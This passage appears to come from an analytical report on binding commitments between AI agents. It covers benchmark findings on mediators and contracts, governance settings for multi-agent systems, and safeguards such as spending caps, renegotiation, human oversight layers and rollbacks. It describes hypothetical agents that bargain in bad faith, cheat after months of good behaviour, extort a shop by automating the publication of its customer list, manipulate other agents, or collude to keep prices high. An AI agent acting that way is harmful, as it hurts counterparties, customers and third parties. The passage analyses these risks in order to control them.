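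Two weaker models, GPT-4o and Qwen, also often failed to delegate to the mediator even when the winning proposal was good, which explains much of the gap between mediators and contracts. The gap disappeared as the models that earned more became more common.

As in the experiments by Christoffersen and colleagues, no model could break a contract or overrule a mediator it had delegated to. The benchmark therefore tests whether models can write and accept enforceable agreements, not whether they keep promises that nobody enforces. It also doesn't cover agents that read each other's code, a case left for future work.

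### What can a firm arrange by itself?

Most of these arrangements need someone other than the two agents to run them. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, advise firms to start by asking who governs the agents that theirs will meet. They distinguish three situations:

- One organisation governs all the agents.
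- Several organisations share an environment with agreed rules.
- Agents meet on the open internet, where no central authority governs them.

A firm should then choose controls that suit its situation, decide whether to deploy the agent at all, and recognise which risks it can't control alone. Reid and colleagues find that controls become harder for a single firm to apply on its own with each step from internal systems to the open internet.

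On that reasoning, the right response to an agent that bargains in bad faith, or behaves well for months and then cheats on a large order, depends on where the firm meets it. If both agents belong to the firm, it can correct or remove the one at fault. In a shared marketplace, members can agree in advance on deposits, time limits for negotiations and grounds for expulsion. With a stranger on the open internet, the firm mainly controls its own agent, so it can cap the size of orders or forbid payment before delivery. Reid and colleagues do not examine cases in which the people behind an agent break the agreed rules, which a marketplace also has to expect.

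### When the power to commit does harm

Hammond and colleagues warn that the power to commit could enable extortion and brinkmanship, and could leave people without a remedy when the stakes are high.

Suppose the selling agent has the shop's customer list and threatens to publish it unless the shop pays $80. Publication would cost the shop $100 and the seller $5. If the shop refuses, the seller gains nothing by publishing, so the shop may well ignore the threat. But if the seller has handed the list to a program that will publish it at midnight unless the money arrives, the shop is better off paying.

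Commitments can also conflict. If two agents are dividing a gain of $100 and each has bound itself to reject any share below $60, they can't reach a deal. An agent that commits first may get its $60, so each has a reason to commit before the other.

Successful agreements may also harm people outside them. Sellers could use the kind of contract that Christoffersen and colleagues studied to keep prices high, by requiring any seller that undercuts the others to pay them. Both Chan and colleagues and Tewolde and colleagues warn that better cooperation among agents may harm other people.

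A binding commitment also makes mistakes harder to undo. Chan and colleagues give the example of an agent that misunderstands its user and commits money to a project the user doesn't support. If a smart contract has already paid out, the user may have no way to get the money back.

### Limits, renegotiation and human review

One response is to limit what agents may commit to. A marketplace could enforce promises to pay and deliver, but refuse to run a program that harms someone who never agreed to it. Requiring consent is not enough, because the shop would agree to pay the $80 once the threat had made refusing worse. Caps on amounts limit losses from mistakes, since an agent that can commit at most $500 can't lose $50,000 on one misunderstanding. Caps can also make contracts fairer, but Christoffersen and colleagues note that this may reduce the total gain. A malicious operator can avoid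 all these limits by using a program that the marketplace doesn't control.

Renegotiation, which Hammond and colleagues favour, may weaken threats more than promises. Suppose a commitment ends whenever both parties agree to cancel it. A buyer that is owed translations won't release the seller without compensation, so the promise holds. But if the shop refuses to pay the $80, both sides would rather cancel the threatened publication than let it happen. The shop knows this, so it has more reason to refuse, though it may still have to pay something for the seller's consent. Levelled-commitment contracts, which let either side leave for a price set in advance, also give an agent a way out of a mistake.

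Human review can catch mistakes before they become binding. Chan and colleagues propose "oversight layers", which flag an agent's risky actions so that a person or a trusted program can step in. Suppose 3 per cent of an agent's commitments are mistakes that cost $400 each, and a $5 review catches 80 per cent of them. Reviewing a commitment then saves $9.60 on average, which is more than the review costs. If only 1 per cent are mistakes, it saves $3.20 and isn't worth doing. People may also start to ignore warnings that come too often, so it makes sense to have them review only large or unusual commitments.

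Chan and colleagues suggest handling errors that get through with "rollbacks", which void or reverse what an agent has done. For instance, two users could agree that a payment will be reversed if an independent monitor finds that one agent manipulated the other. No rollback can make a published customer list private again, and users who can easily undo mistakes may supervise their agents less carefully. Rollbacks also make promises less believable. If the shop can reverse any payment for a week, the seller can't count on the money until the week is over and may wait until then to start translating.
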